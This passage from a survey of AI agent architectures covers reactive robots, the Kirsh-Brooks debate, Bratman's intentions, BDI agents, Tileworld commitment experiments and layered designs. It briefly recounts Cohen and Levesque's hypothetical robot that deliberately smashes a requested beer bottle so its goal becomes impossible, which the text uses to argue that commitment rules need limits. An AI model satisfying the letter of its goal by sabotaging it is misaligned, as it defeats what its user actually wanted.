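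Herbert did not plan paths or build maps, though an observer could easily have thought it did. It picked up cans more than 100 times and navigated reliably for many hours. It performed the whole task from start to finish only in one final demonstration. Brooks blames this limited record on the chips, which came loose after 15 minutes or less on average. The demonstration shows that the task is possible without memory, but it is little evidence of how reliably Herbert could do it.

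### What reactive agents find difficult

One of Wooldridge's objections to purely reactive agents is that, without a model, they have to find everything they need for a decision in their immediate surroundings. Suppose the rock-collecting robots drop their samples on the ground beside the mothership. By the rules above, a robot that has just dropped a sample detects it and picks it up again. It is then carrying a sample at the base, so it drops the sample and repeats the cycle forever. Nothing in the robot's surroundings distinguishes a delivered rock from a newly discovered one. A designer can prevent this by programming the robots to ignore samples at the base, but has to think of the problem first.

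A related objection is that such agents can't take account of anything far away or in the future. Wooldridge also finds it hard to see how they could learn from experience. And because the overall behaviour emerges from the interaction of the parts with the environment, designers have no systematic way to produce the behaviour they want and must rely on trial and error. This becomes much harder as they add layers. Agents that work well typically have fewer than ten layers, and beyond that the interactions become too complex to understand. If any combination of behaviours can be active at once, ten behaviours give about 1,000 combinations and twenty give about a million, although choosing an action with twenty behaviours still takes very little computation.

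Brooks had partial answers to most of these objections by 1991. His robots could have internal state, so they didn't have to be purely reactive. One of them, Toto, explored offices and built a map of landmarks such as walls and corridors. Its designer, Maja Mataric, gave each landmark its own small group of state machines, linked to those of neighbouring landmarks. When a higher layer selected a destination, a signal spread through these links from the destination to the robot's position, adding up the length of each route, and indicated which way to go. Toto could therefore head for a place it couldn't currently sense, with no central planner or list of symbols. This largely answers the objection about short horizons, at least for navigation.

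A six-legged robot learned to walk in a minute or two, with about 20 trials per leg. The behaviours on each leg used negative feedback from sensors on the robot's belly to learn when to become active. However, engineers had already given the robot those behaviours. Brooks admits that his group had not managed to get a robot to learn a new behaviour, and that an attempt to do this by simulated evolution had failed.

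Discussing the number of layers, he admits that nobody could yet show that his approach would scale to arbitrarily complex systems, but says the same was true of symbolic methods. His group had begun to switch whole parts of the network on and off, which he thought gave them "breathing room" by reducing the number of behaviours that could interact at once.

### Kirsh and Brooks

Kirsh (1991) gave a thorough philosophical reply to Brooks in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man*. He reads Brooks as claiming that about 97 per cent of human activity needs no concepts and runs on the same kinds of control that insects use. Kirsh prefers to talk about concepts because he finds "representation" too vague. The signals in the wires of Brooks's robots vary with things in the world, and if that is enough for representation, Brooks already accepts it. Having a concept requires more. An agent with the concept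 *red* can recognise that both apples and paint can be red, and can consider whether some other thing might be red even if it isn't.

Kirsh concedes that in some tasks the situation itself contains enough information to determine what to do, provided the agent knows where to look. In a jigsaw puzzle, for example, a player doesn't need to think ahead, because each piece either fits or doesn't, a correct placement never spoils a later one, and a player who is unsure can try a piece and see.

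Making tea for guests is different, because it requires knowing how many people are coming and whether the loaded tray can be carried safely to the parlour. Simple control systems can handle the pouring and stirring, but not the decision about what to put on the tray. Kirsh thinks much of human life is like this. An agent needs more information than its present surroundings provide if it has to predict what other people will do, prepare for a danger it can't yet see, or follow a recipe.

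He also answers the claim that thinking is too slow for real life. A speaker chooses among dozens of words in a few hundred milliseconds, and that choice must involve concepts of some kind. Nobody knew how people did this, but it showed that conceptual processing could be fast. If so, calculative rationality counts against slow methods of reasoning, such as proof in first-order logic, but not against reasoning in general.

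Kirsh's other examples are about flexibility. A robot that grasps cola cans by looking for a streak of red can't grasp a coffee cup, and adding a new layer for every object would be endless. A robot that ranks its drives in a fixed order can decide whether to eat or drink, but it will struggle to choose between a dull breakfast now and a five-course lunch later, because that choice depends on taste, comfort and diet as well as hunger. When a radio repairer's usual tricks fail, the repairer can work out why the set is broken, but a robot whose behaviours fail can only fall back on simpler ones.

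Brooks accepts partial models that serve a particular task, and says it is a misreading to claim that he allows robots no representation at all. He cites Toto as a robot that makes predictions, has goals and forms plans without any central or symbolic representation. He also denies exaggerating his case to win people over while privately expecting that robots would need a mixture of reasoning and reacting. He thinks putting a reasoning system on top of a reactive one only postpones the reasoning system's limits. He expects thought and consciousness to emerge as robots deal with more complex worlds, though he says that whether he is right is an empirical question.

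Toto shows that behaviour-based robots can use maps, but it is a weak reply to Kirsh. Kirsh emphasises the human ability to use hints, which often come from someone who sees the situation from a different position. A person who is told that the corridor behind the lift is closed until Friday can combine this with what they already know, plan around it, and forget about it on Friday. Toto can use its map only for the routes that its state machines compute, and nothing in its design allows it to take in advice like this.

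Several of Kirsh's arguments, on the other hand, show only that it is hard to see how a robot could do something without concepts, which is weaker than showing that it can't. His appeal to evolution doesn't settle much either, because he and Brooks have different explanations for why human reasoning appeared so quickly by evolutionary standards. Brooks takes this speed as a sign that the difficult work was already done, while Kirsh suggests that language sped up the process by letting people store knowledge and pass it on.

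Kirsh's and Brooks's positions are also closer than they look. Kirsh allows that a system might have concepts without containing anything we could identify as a symbol, as long as it can apply what it knows systematically to new cases. Brooks objects to symbols and central models, so he could accept such a system. They still disagree about whether engineers could ever build one by adding layers to an insect-like robot. Steels's rock collectors are a favourite example of doing without symbolic representations, but in *Intelligence with Representation* he came to think that robots need more than layers. He argues that they may not need symbolic representations for much of perception and movement, but that these become crucial for higher levels of cognition. He proposes that robots develop their own by playing language games with one another. There is also now a theorem that agents able to achieve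 a wide enough range of goals must contain a model of their world, although the model need not resemble Shakey's.

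## When should an agent keep to its plan, and when should it reconsider?

If an agent reasons too slowly to keep up with its environment, its designer can have it reason less often. The agent decides what to do, keeps to that decision for a while, and uses the time it saves to act. This works only while the decision remains a good one, so the agent also needs a way to tell when to reconsider.

### Why form intentions in advance?

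*Planning and the Stability of Intention*, by the philosopher Bratman, gives two reasons why people form intentions about the future instead of waiting until the time comes to decide. The first is that people are "not frictionless deliberators". Deliberation takes time, and people often have little of it when they need to act, so deciding early lets them act on thinking they have already done. The second is that intentions help people coordinate. Once a traveller has decided to fly home on Sunday evening, her husband can plan to meet the plane, and she can arrange the rest of her weekend around the flight.

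Her plan is still partial, because it doesn't include a way of getting to the airport. She could take the afternoon limousine, but she has arranged to meet an old friend then, so she rules it out without weighing its merits. She can take a cab or a bus after the meeting, and she compares their speed and convenience with their cost. Because she already intends to go home and to meet her friend, she only has to choose between these two options, and she doesn't have to reconsider whether to go home.

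An agent has good reasons to leave some details of its plans open. According to Bratman, Israel and Pollack's *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (1988), detailed plans for the far future are often a waste of effort because the world may change in ways the agent can't anticipate. A partial plan is also compatible with more of the agent's other plans. Someone who plans to spend all their cash at lunch can't also plan to buy a book with cash, but they can plan to buy the book and decide later to use a credit card.

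Practical reasoning, or reasoning about what to do, combines deliberation, which is choosing goals, with means-ends reasoning, which is working out how to achieve them. Deliberation produces intentions, which shape later reasoning. Wooldridge gives the example of a graduate who intends to become an academic. He applies for a PhD, and if one university rejects him, he tries another. He stops considering goals that conflict with an academic career, such as getting rich, and makes other plans on the assumption that he will succeed. He keeps the intention until he achieves it, finds that he can't, or loses his reason for having it. For example, if he chose academia because it looked easy, he might lose that reason on learning that academics have to teach.

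Donald Davidson gave intentions less weight, comparing an intention to an interim report, which gives a person no general reason to act on it if their view of the situation turns out to be wrong. Bratman replies that reconsidering takes time and effort, partly because people build other plans on the first one. Suppose the traveller hears of a slightly cheaper flight on Monday. To decide whether to change, she has to consider another night at the hotel, her husband's week and her own work on Monday morning. She can reasonably ignore the cheaper flight even if she would have chosen it after thinking it over, because the effort of thinking it over might outweigh the saving.

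### The belief-desire-intention loop

Bratman's account became the basis of the belief-desire-intention (BDI) architecture, which Georgeff, Pell and colleagues describe as possibly the best known model of practical reasoning agents. A BDI agent stores a set of beliefs $B$ about its environment, a set of desires $D$, meaning the options open to it, and a set of intentions $I$, meaning what it has committed itself to bringing about. In Wooldridge's version, the agent goes through four steps each time it receives a percept $p$:

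$$\begin{aligned}
B &:= brf(B, p) \\
D &:= options(B, I) \\
I &:= filter(B, D, I) \\
&\;\text{return } execute(I)
\end{aligned}$$

The belief revision function, $brf$, updates the beliefs to take account of the percept. The function $options$ generates options that are consistent with the agent's beliefs and existing intentions, and $filter$ decides which intentions to keep, drop or adopt. Finally, $execute$ picks an intention that the agent can carry out directly and returns the action. (Wooldridge's printed listing has $options(D, I)$ in the second step, which must be a slip, because he defines the function on beliefs and intentions.)

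Suppose a delivery robot intends to take a parcel to number 12 and sees that the underpass on its route has flooded. It adds the flood to its beliefs. The options are now to cross by the footbridge or go round by the main road, and the robot adopts the footbridge as a new intention. On later passes this intention leads to more specific ones, such as turning left at the next corner, until the robot reaches something that its motors can do. The filter can't introduce intentions from nowhere. Wooldridge requires that

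$$filter(B, D, I) \subseteq I \cup D$$

so every intention is either one the agent already had or one of its current options.

This loop doesn't save much thinking, because the agent generates options and deliberates after every percept. Schut and Wooldridge, in *Principles of Intention Reconsideration*, use a version that also stores a plan and adds a test, $reconsider(B, I)$. If the test returns "true", the agent deliberates and, if necessary, makes a new plan. Otherwise it carries out the next action in its current plan. The test has to take much less computation than the deliberation it controls, or the agent might as well deliberate every time.

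The Procedural Reasoning System (PRS), which Michael Georgeff and Amy Lansky developed in the 1980s, reduces the computation needed for means-ends reasoning instead. Its designers give it a library of ready-made plans, each with a description of the goal it serves and the situations it suits. To achieve a goal, PRS looks for a suitable plan instead of building one from individual actions, as Shakey's planner did. A step in a plan can itself be a goal, and PRS waits until it reaches that step to choose how to achieve it, when it has more recent information. PRS deliberates in a similar way, using "meta-level" plans that change its intentions while it runs.

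*Managing Deliberation and Reasoning in Real-Time AI Systems* (Ingrand and Georgeff, 1990) describes the control of deliberation as one of the hardest problems in designing systems that must reason in real time. PRS coped well enough that engineers used it to diagnose faults in the space shuttle's reaction control system and to manage air traffic at Sydney airport. But it relies on a library of plans that people have to write, so it has nothing to look up when a situation fits none of them.

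### A filter and an override

Bratman and colleagues' own design, later known as IRMA (Intelligent Resource-bounded Machine Architecture), concentrates on limiting what the agent deliberates about. New options come from two components. A means-end reasoner suggests ways of completing existing plans, and an opportunity analyser suggests responses to changes in the environment. Each option then goes through a compatibility filter, which blocks it if it conflicts with the agent's plans. (Wooldridge's $filter$ is the deliberation itself, whereas IRMA's filter comes before deliberation.)

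The compatibility filter has to be quick, so it may need to be crude. For example, it could check only whether two activities overlap in time and place. Bratman and colleagues accept that a filter may be "leaky", letting through some options that conflict with the plan, or "clogged", blocking some that don't.

An agent with only this filter would never abandon an intention for a better option that conflicted with it. IRMA therefore has a filter override, which runs alongside the filter and checks for signs that a conflicting option deserves attention anyway. If there are any, the agent weighs the new option against its existing intention, and may still keep the intention. Bratman and colleagues call an agent cautious when a conflicting option triggers the override and bold when it doesn't.

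They illustrate the possible outcomes with Rosie, a robot that repairs computer equipment. Rosie sets out to fix a terminal's display by replacing the cathode-ray tube, and brings a new tube along.

| What Rosie finds | What Rosie does | Was it worth it? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone has turned the contrast right down | Reconsiders, and turns it up | Yes: this is far cheaper than a new tube |
| Repairing the old tube would be slightly better than replacing it | Reconsiders, and repairs it | No: the decision cost more than the repair saved |
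| The old tube is repairable but would soon fail again | Reconsiders, and replaces it as planned | No: the thinking changed nothing |
| There is a spare tube on site, worse than the one Rosie brought | Carries on | Yes |
| The spare is slightly better, and comparing the two would be easy | Carries on | No: a quick comparison would have paid off |
| The spare is slightly better, but comparing the two would hold up important work | Carries on | Yes |

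In the last case, Rosie installs the worse tube but still does the right thing, because choosing the better one would have taken more effort than it was worth. A critic who looked only at the finished repair would count the choice as a mistake.

No override can get every case right. Cariani argues in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents* that an override that triggered only when deliberation was going to favour the new option would already have done the deliberating, so the agent could simply adopt the option. The designer has to settle for rules that do well on average. If tubes are expensive, Rosie should probably reconsider whenever there is an alternative to using one. If all tubes are much alike, it should ignore other tubes once it has chosen one. Making Rosie less likely to waste time thinking also makes it more likely to miss something useful.

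### When to give up an intention

Other researchers tried to define commitment in logic. In 1990, Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque built a theory of intention around what they called a persistent goal. Slightly simplified, agent $x$ has the persistent goal $p$ if

$$\text{Goal}(x, \text{Later}(p)) \;\wedge\; \text{Bel}(x, \neg p) \;\wedge\; \text{Before}\big(\text{Bel}(x,p) \vee \text{Bel}(x, \Box\neg p),\; \neg\text{Goal}(x, \text{Later}(p))\big)$$

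The agent wants $p$ to become true and believes that $p$ isn't true yet. It keeps the goal at least until it believes either that $p$ is true or that $p$ will never be true (written $\Box\neg p$).

Cohen and Levesque knew that this kind of condition isn't enough by itself. In their example, an owner asks a household robot for the last bottle of beer, and the robot fetches the bottle but deliberately smashes it. It later explains that it had to keep its commitment only until the goal was achieved or impossible, and smashing the bottle made the goal impossible. The robot followed this rule, so a theory of commitment also has to limit what an agent may do in the meantime. Cohen and Levesque also let a goal depend on a reason, so that the agent can drop the goal when it no longer believes the reason. A robot fetching beer because its owner is thirsty can then stop if the owner drinks some water.

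Rao and Georgeff (1995) distinguish three commitment strategies by the changes that can make an agent drop an intention. A delivery robot with a parcel for number 12 might use any of them:

| Strategy | The agent keeps the intention until | The robot's behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | It believes it has achieved it | Keeps trying to reach the house after learning that there is no way through |
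| Single-minded | It believes it has achieved it, or that it can't | Gives up if there is no way through, but still delivers if the customer cancels |
| Open-minded | It believes it has achieved it, or it no longer has the goal | Also gives up if the customer cancels |

Open-minded commitment is probably best for a robot with unlimited time to think. But these definitions concern what the agent does once its beliefs or goals have changed. They don't specify how often it should check for changes or think through their consequences. A single-minded robot that never checks for changes will behave just like a blindly committed one, so the right amount of checking has to be determined separately.

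### Tileworld

Pollack and Ringuette created a simple game in *Introducing the Tileworld* (1990) for measuring when an agent should keep to its plan and when it should reconsider. The agent moves around a grid, avoiding obstacles and pushing tiles into holes. Each hole is worth a certain number of points, and objects appear and disappear while the agent is thinking or moving. The game is an abstract version of a robot delivering messages in an office, and experimenters can control how fast the grid changes.

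Their agent used a version of IRMA. One of its methods of deliberation rated each hole $h$ by

$$LV(h) = \frac{score(h)}{dist(a,h) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} 2\, dist(h,t_i)}$$

where $a$ is the agent and $t_1, \dots, t_n$ are the tiles needed to fill the hole. The distances to the tiles count double because the agent has to go out to each tile and come back. A hole worth 12 points that is four squares from the agent, and needs tiles that are one and three squares from the hole, scores $12/(4 + 2 + 6) = 1$. The filter override was simpler and looked only at points. It triggered if a new hole was worth more than the current one by over some threshold $v$. With $v = 3$, an agent heading for a 5-point hole would ignore a 7-point hole but stop to consider one worth 9.

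In *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, Kinny and Georgeff (1991) simplified the game by removing the tiles, so the agent scored by reaching a hole before it vanished. They measured effectiveness as the agent's share of the maximum possible score, and averaged five games for each point on their graphs. The cautious agent made a new plan after every step, a second agent after four steps, and the bold agent only after finishing its plan. Kinny and Georgeff also varied how fast the world changed and how long planning took.

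The bold agent did well when the world changed slowly, because it was walking while the cautious agent replanned routes it already had. Caution tended to do better when the world changed quickly, since the bold agent spent much of its time walking towards holes that no longer existed. Longer planning times put the cautious agent at a disadvantage because it had to plan at every step.

Wooldridge's textbook summary reports the results for slow and fast worlds and concludes that different environments require different strategies. Kinny and Georgeff also tested a bold agent that replanned if its target vanished, and it beat the more cautious agents at every rate of change. The summary leaves out this result, which may be the most useful one. It shows that even in the faster worlds, replanning in response to the right event worked better than replanning more often.

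### A worked example

A small calculation shows why this agent does so well. Suppose a hole is ten steps away and has a fixed chance $q$ of vanishing during each step. Making a plan costs one unit, the same as taking a step. The expected number of steps that the agent begins while the hole still exists is

$$N = \sum_{j=0}^{9} (1-q)^j = \frac{1-(1-q)^{10}}{q}$$

A bold agent that never checks takes all ten steps, so it wastes $10 - N$ of them on average. A cautious agent plans before every step and stops once the hole has disappeared, so it wastes no steps but makes $N$ plans on average. If $q$ is 2 per cent, $N$ is about 9.1, so the bold agent wastes 0.9 steps and the cautious agent makes 9.1 plans. If $q$ is 20 per cent, $N$ falls to about 4.5, so the bold agent wastes 5.5 steps and the cautious agent makes 4.5 plans.

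The bold agent also has to make one plan, and we can add the agent that replans every four steps and the one that replans only when the hole vanishes:

| Agent | Plans + wasted steps at 2% | Plans + wasted steps at 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Never checks | 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 | 1 + 5.5 = 6.5 |
| Replans before every step | 9.1 + 0 = 9.1 | 4.5 + 0 = 4.5 |
| Replans every four steps | 2.8 + 0.2 = 3.0 | 1.6 + 1.5 = 3.1 |
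| Replans only when the hole vanishes | 1 + 0 = 1 | 1 + 0 = 1 |

(A plan made after the hole has gone counts towards the next hole, because every agent needs that plan.) The cautious agent starts to do better than the one that never checks when $q$ reaches about 14 per cent. Replanning every four steps is a reasonable compromise and does better than either of them at 20 per cent. The agent that replans only when the hole vanishes wastes the least effort at both rates, because it makes no unnecessary plans and stops walking towards a hole once it has gone.

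That result assumes that noticing a change takes no time, which was reasonable in Kinny and Georgeff's simplified world because their agents always had complete knowledge of the grid. Suppose instead that each glance at the hole takes as long as $c$ steps. Glancing before every step then adds the equivalent of $cN$ steps and saves $10 - N$ wasted steps, so it is worthwhile only if $c < (10 - N)/N$. At 20 per cent, a glance could take longer than a whole step and still be worthwhile, but at 2 per cent it has to take less than a tenth as long as a step. For a robot whose target is round a corner, looking may take longer than that.

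The calculation assumes that the hole is equally likely to vanish at every step, that no better hole ever appears, and that nothing changes while the agent plans. In Tileworld, the hole may vanish during planning, so the cautious agent does worse there than the calculation suggests. The agent that watches only its own target also misses any new hole that opens nearby, and a designer might want it to notice those too.

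### A larger replication

In *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, Pollack repeated the test in a richer Tileworld. The agent in the original had so little to deliberate about that the drawbacks of deliberating were hard to study. In the new version, tiles and holes had shapes, and a tile earned more points if it matched the hole's shape. The agent could carry several tiles at once, but this burned fuel faster, and it had to refuel at a gas station.

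The experiment combined 14 levels of commitment with 11 rates of change and ran 51 trials of each combination, or 7,854 in all. The most committed agent seldom reconsidered before finishing its plan, while the least committed stopped to consider every change it perceived. The most committed agent scored higher on average than the least committed at every rate of change, but the difference wasn't statistically significant at the slowest or fastest rate. The difference was clearest at middling rates. The $t$ statistic, which measures the difference relative to the random variation in scores, rose from 1.1 at the slowest rate to 7.0 at a rate of 20, then fell to 0.7 at the fastest rate, 60.

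Pollack's explanation is that ignoring options brings both more benefit and more harm as the world speeds up. The agent has more options to consider and less time to consider them, so ignoring most of them helps more. But it also completes a smaller share of the available tasks, so each missed opportunity matters more. The agents usually had time for everything in the slowest world, and both did badly in the fastest.

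Pollack rightly presents this as a replication of Kinny and Georgeff's finding that filtering works. But the committed agent never did worse than the cautious one in Pollack's experiment, as it could in a fast-changing world in Kinny and Georgeff's basic comparison. One likely reason is that Pollack used IRMA's original idea of filtering, in which an important enough option can still trigger the override, so even the committed agent could respond to such options. Deliberation also involved more in the richer game, so avoiding it probably saved more effort.

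### Choosing how committed to be

In these experiments the designer fixed the agent's level of commitment in advance, which is a problem if nobody knows how fast the world will change. Schut and Wooldridge wanted the agent to set its own level. They adapted an idea from Russell and Wefald, who treat deliberation as an action with an estimated value. The agent compares this value with that of the next step in its plan and does whichever is worth more.

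In Tileworld, this comes down to a short rule. The agent deliberates if

$$dist > \frac{avedist}{newholes}$$

where $dist$ is the distance to its target, $avedist$ is its average distance from all the squares on the grid, and $newholes$ is its estimate of how many holes have appeared since it last deliberated. Suppose the average distance is 10 and the agent estimates that two holes have appeared. It will carry on towards a target three squares away, but stop to deliberate if its target is seven squares away, because one of the new holes is likely to be closer.

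Schut and Wooldridge tested this adaptive agent on a 20 × 20 grid against a bold agent and a cautious one. When planning took no time, the adaptive agent beat both at every rate of change. The bold agent beat the cautious one up to a rate of about 28, and the cautious agent did better above that. As planning time increased, the cautious agent's performance fell most and the adaptive agent's lead over the bold one shrank. When a plan took four time steps, the adaptive and bold agents were about equally effective, but the adaptive agent moved much less. Schut and Wooldridge count this as a saving, which is fair if moving uses fuel.

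The adaptive agent also became less committed to its plans as planning took longer, although slower planning should make it plan less often. Schut and Wooldridge attribute this to the fact that more can happen during a longer planning period, which makes it worth replanning sooner. That may be part of the reason, but the rule above also doesn't penalize planning time. A longer planning period only raises the estimate of new holes, which makes the agent deliberate again sooner. Their general theory does subtract a penalty for time, and including it in the Tileworld rule might have made the agent more effective when planning was slow.

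The comparison also left out the strongest alternative, an agent that watches its target and replans if the target disappears. Schut and Wooldridge's bold agent never replanned while carrying out a plan, so beating it doesn't show that the adaptive rule is better than this simpler one. Schut and Wooldridge also acknowledge that they gave the adaptive agent accurate statistics on how often holes appeared, and that an agent in an unfamiliar environment would have to learn these.

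### Are intentions worth having at all?

All these experiments compare planners with each other. In *On Approximating the Best Decision for an Autonomous Agent*, Simari and Parsons asked how far a BDI agent falls short of the best possible behavior. In principle, an agent could use an optimal policy, a complete table of the best action in every situation. It would then not need intentions, because looking up the right action takes almost no time.

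As with Russell and Norvig's table for chess, the trouble is the size. On an $n \times n$ grid, the agent can be in any of $n^2$ squares and each square may or may not contain a hole, so the number of states is

$$n^2 \, 2^{n^2}$$

This comes to about a million for a 4 × 4 grid, 839 million for a 5 × 5 grid and over $10^{16}$ for a 7 × 7 grid. Simari and Parsons could calculate exact policies only for the smallest of these worlds. For larger ones they used approximations, such as a policy based on only the three nearest holes, or one that combines solutions for four overlapping 4 × 4 grids into a window around the agent.

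On a 7 × 7 grid, the best approximation beat the BDI agent even when planning took the BDI agent no time. On a 20 × 20 grid, the BDI agent did far better when the world changed slowly and was never worse at higher speeds, even though each plan now took it two time steps. It could consider every hole on the grid, whereas the approximation's window showed only those within three squares. Simari and Parsons call these results preliminary, and their approximations were fairly crude. Still, the results fit Bratman's starting point, because commitment helped in the world that was too large to work out in full.

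### What should trigger reconsideration?

It is easy to specify what an agent should look out for in Tileworld, but Cariani argues that the rules that work there don't carry over well to other tasks. For example, an agent might need five more points to finish its task and be heading for a distant 10-point hole when a 5-point hole opens beside it. The new hole would let it finish sooner, but Pollack and Ringuette's override ignores it because it is worth fewer points. Replanning after a fixed number of steps can be used in any task, but it doesn't take into account what has changed. Cariani also prefers "stubborn" to "bold" as the word for an agent that never reconsiders.

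Fixing this by comparing how desirable the two options are overall would require nearly as much thinking as the override was supposed to save, because working out overall desirability is most of what deliberation does. Cariani doubts that Schut and Wooldridge's approach avoids the problem. Their rule is quick to compute, but it relies on a few handpicked features of Tileworld, and describing it as reasoning about reasoning adds little.

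Cariani proposes that an agent should reconsider when a conflicting option is good enough in some single respect that it can assess with almost no effort. In the example above, the new hole's closeness would be enough. If the option turns out to be poor in every other respect, the agent loses only the time spent deliberating, because the override doesn't commit it to the option. The proposal only narrows the problem, because the designer still has to choose which respects to check and what thresholds to set.

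Bratman thinks that people mostly rely on habits instead of any such calculation, and rarely deliberate about whether to reconsider. A habit of sticking to plans is reasonable if it serves a person well enough over the long run, including by making them someone others can rely on. This raises a familiar objection to following rules. If it is obvious to a person that changing the plan would be better, even allowing for the effort of rethinking, then carrying on out of habit would be a kind of superstition. Bratman agrees that they should reconsider in that case, unless they have some reason to distrust their own judgment.

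Edward McClennen disagrees, using a version of a puzzle by Gregory Kavka. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight, you intend to drink a toxin the following afternoon. The toxin will make you ill but do no lasting harm. A machine tests whether you have the intention and are capable of acting on it. If you pass, the money reaches your account in the morning, so by the afternoon you have nothing to gain by drinking. But if you know at midnight that you will reconsider, you will fail the test. McClennen recommends being the kind of person who carries out such plans, because that policy wins the million. Bratman replies that drinking would be silly once the afternoon comes, so a person who thinks it through won't do it.

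But he suspects that the answer may be different for someone designing an artificial agent. A person in the puzzle has to justify both the policy and, the next day, the drink, while the designer has to justify only the policy. The designer can therefore choose whatever rules for reconsideration work best over the long run. A designer who expected many such offers could build a machine that never reconsidered in the afternoon, and it would pass the test. It would be sensible to make an exception for cases where the billionaire hadn't paid.

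## How can one agent both react quickly and plan ahead?

Brooks's robots could avoid people in a corridor without planning, while Shakey could plan but was far too slow to avoid moving people. An obvious way to combine these abilities is to give one agent a subsystem for each. Designers usually arrange the subsystems in layers, with fast reactions at the bottom and slower reasoning above. Wooldridge called this the most popular general class of agent architecture at the time. The difficulty is deciding which layer controls the agent at any moment.

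### Horizontal and vertical layers

In a horizontally layered architecture, every layer receives sensor readings and can propose actions, so each layer is almost an agent itself. This makes it easy to add a new kind of behaviour, but the layers' proposals may conflict. For example, a car's reactive layer may propose braking while its planning layer proposes accelerating to overtake. So these architectures generally include a mediator that decides which layer gets control. With $n$ layers that can each suggest $m$ actions, the designer may have to consider $m^n$ combinations of suggestions.

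In a vertically layered architecture, at most one layer handles the sensor input and at most one produces the actions. In the one-pass version, control goes through the layers in order and the last one produces the action. In the two-pass version, information goes up through the layers and commands come back down, much as in a company. Each layer deals only with its neighbours, so there are $n-1$ boundaries with at most $m^2$ pairs of actions at each, or $m^2(n-1)$ in total. With five possible actions per layer, the numbers are:

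| Layers | Horizontal, $m^n$ | Vertical, at most $m^2(n-1)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 25 |
| 3 | 125 | 50 |
| 4 | 625 | 75 |
| 6 | 15,625 | 125 |

Vertical layering makes no difference with two layers, but helps a great deal with six. But control has to pass through every layer, so one faulty layer can disable the whole agent. In a horizontal design, the reactive layer can still keep the car off the kerb after the planner has failed.

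### TouringMachines

Ferguson (1992), in *TouringMachines*, describes a horizontal architecture for simulated vehicles that share roads with one another and have to reach their destinations by a deadline. (Ferguson calls the layers "vertical", following Brooks, but they are horizontal in Wooldridge's sense.)

The reactive layer consists of fixed rules, such as turning away when the kerb gets too close. The planning layer builds a route from a library of partial plans and fills in the details along the way. The modelling layer uses models of what the car and the other vehicles are trying to do to predict conflicts, such as two cars reaching the same point at the same time. It can then give the planning layer new goals to resolve these conflicts.

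In each short time slice, every layer can submit at most one command, and the car carries out at most one. Two kinds of control rule settle conflicts between the layers. At the start of a slice, *censors* remove items from what a layer perceives. At the end, *suppressors* remove commands that a layer has submitted. Each layer otherwise operates as if it alone controlled the car.

Suppose the car comes up behind a slower one and will miss its deadline if it stays there. The modelling layer predicts the delay and gives the planning layer the goal of overtaking. Overtaking means crossing a lane marking, but the reactive layer has a rule for steering away from lane markings, so it issues a command to turn back. One of Ferguson's suppressors deletes that command when the car intends to overtake, and the car pulls out. The reactive layer can still make the car swerve if an obstacle appears, because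 the suppressor applies only to the layer's response to lane markings.

Censors are riskier. In one of Ferguson's examples, a censor hides a particular obstacle from the reactive layer because another layer is meant to deal with it. If that layer fails, the reactive layer can't respond to the obstacle either, even though it might have prevented a collision.

No layer has permanent priority. A car waiting at a red light will drive through it if another vehicle is about to hit it from behind, even though stopping at red lights is one of its goals. For this to work, the designer has to write the suppressors so that at most one applies in any situation and at most one command remains. That requires foreseeing which of the $m^n$ possible combinations of commands will conflict.

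### InteRRaP

*Integrating Agent Interaction into a Planner-Reactor Architecture* (Müller and Pischel, 1994) applies two-pass vertical layering to a similar traffic problem. Its architecture, InteRRaP, controls simulated forklifts that load and unload trucks. It has a behaviour layer for reactions and routines, a planning layer for the forklift's own tasks, and a cooperation layer for plans that involve other forklifts. A layer that can't deal with a situation passes it to the layer above (bottom-up activation). A higher layer carries out its decisions through the layers below (top-down execution).

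Here, too, another vehicle may be in the way. Suppose forklift $i$ meets forklift $j$ in a narrow corridor between two shelves:

1. The behaviour layer of $i$ recognises the conflict and asks the planning layer to resolve it.
2. The planning layer has no plan for this situation, so it passes the problem to the cooperation layer.
3. The cooperation layer selects a joint plan from a library and negotiates with $j$ until both forklifts accept a plan.
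4. It turns the joint plan into instructions for $i$: move aside, signal to $j$, drive forward, wait for $j$'s signal, and move back into line.
5. The planning layer carries out these instructions by activating routines in the behaviour layer.

The lower layers keep running throughout, so $i$ can still dodge a third forklift that approaches too fast. Dodging requires no knowledge of any forklift's goals. But whether a stationary forklift is a problem depends on where $i$ is going, and swapping places also depends on where $j$ is going. Each higher layer can use more of this information and usually takes longer to do so.

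A lower layer may handle a problem that a higher one could solve better. Fischer, Müller and Pischel (1994), in *Unifying Control in a Layered Agent Architecture*, count a layer as competent if it has a matching reaction or plan, however poor. They suggest also requiring a minimum quality, so that a forklift with only a bad plan of its own would ask for cooperation. This could matter in a busy loading dock, where they report that blocking becomes very frequent as the number of forklifts rises, and finding new routes individually then takes too much effort.

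### A layer between planning and control

Robot builders developed a different set of three layers, partly because of problems with Brooks's subsumption architecture. *On Three-Layer Architectures* (Gat, 1998) cites a complaint that subsumption's higher layers interfered with the internal workings of the lower ones, so engineers couldn't design the layers independently. In two later robots, Tooth and Rocky III, the higher layers instead gave the lower ones input or advice. The robots collected small objects reliably in many dozens of trials, but engineers had to rewrite their program to change the task.

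At least three groups then arrived at much the same solution independently. They put a *sequencer* between the fast controller and the slow planner, which Gat calls the deliberator. Gat explains the division by the information each component stores:

| Component | Task | Stored information |
|---|---|---|
| Controller | Runs simple behaviours, such as following a wall | As little as possible, and only briefly |
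| Sequencer | Chooses which behaviour to run next and responds to failures | Memories of the past |
| Deliberator | Does slow work such as planning | Predictions about the future |

Stored information can go out of date, which is a reason to keep it out of the controller. But sonar can miss a smooth wall when the sound bounces off at an angle and never returns, and a robot with no memory may then hit the wall. The sequencer can remember that the wall was there a moment ago. The sequencer also has to act quickly, so it usually doesn't search through possible futures.

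Gat accepts that the controller may sometimes fail, but thinks it should detect the failure so that another component can respond. For example, his robot Alfred turned away from obstacles on its left or right. If an obstacle was straight ahead, the controller had no basis for choosing a side, so the sequencer made the decision.

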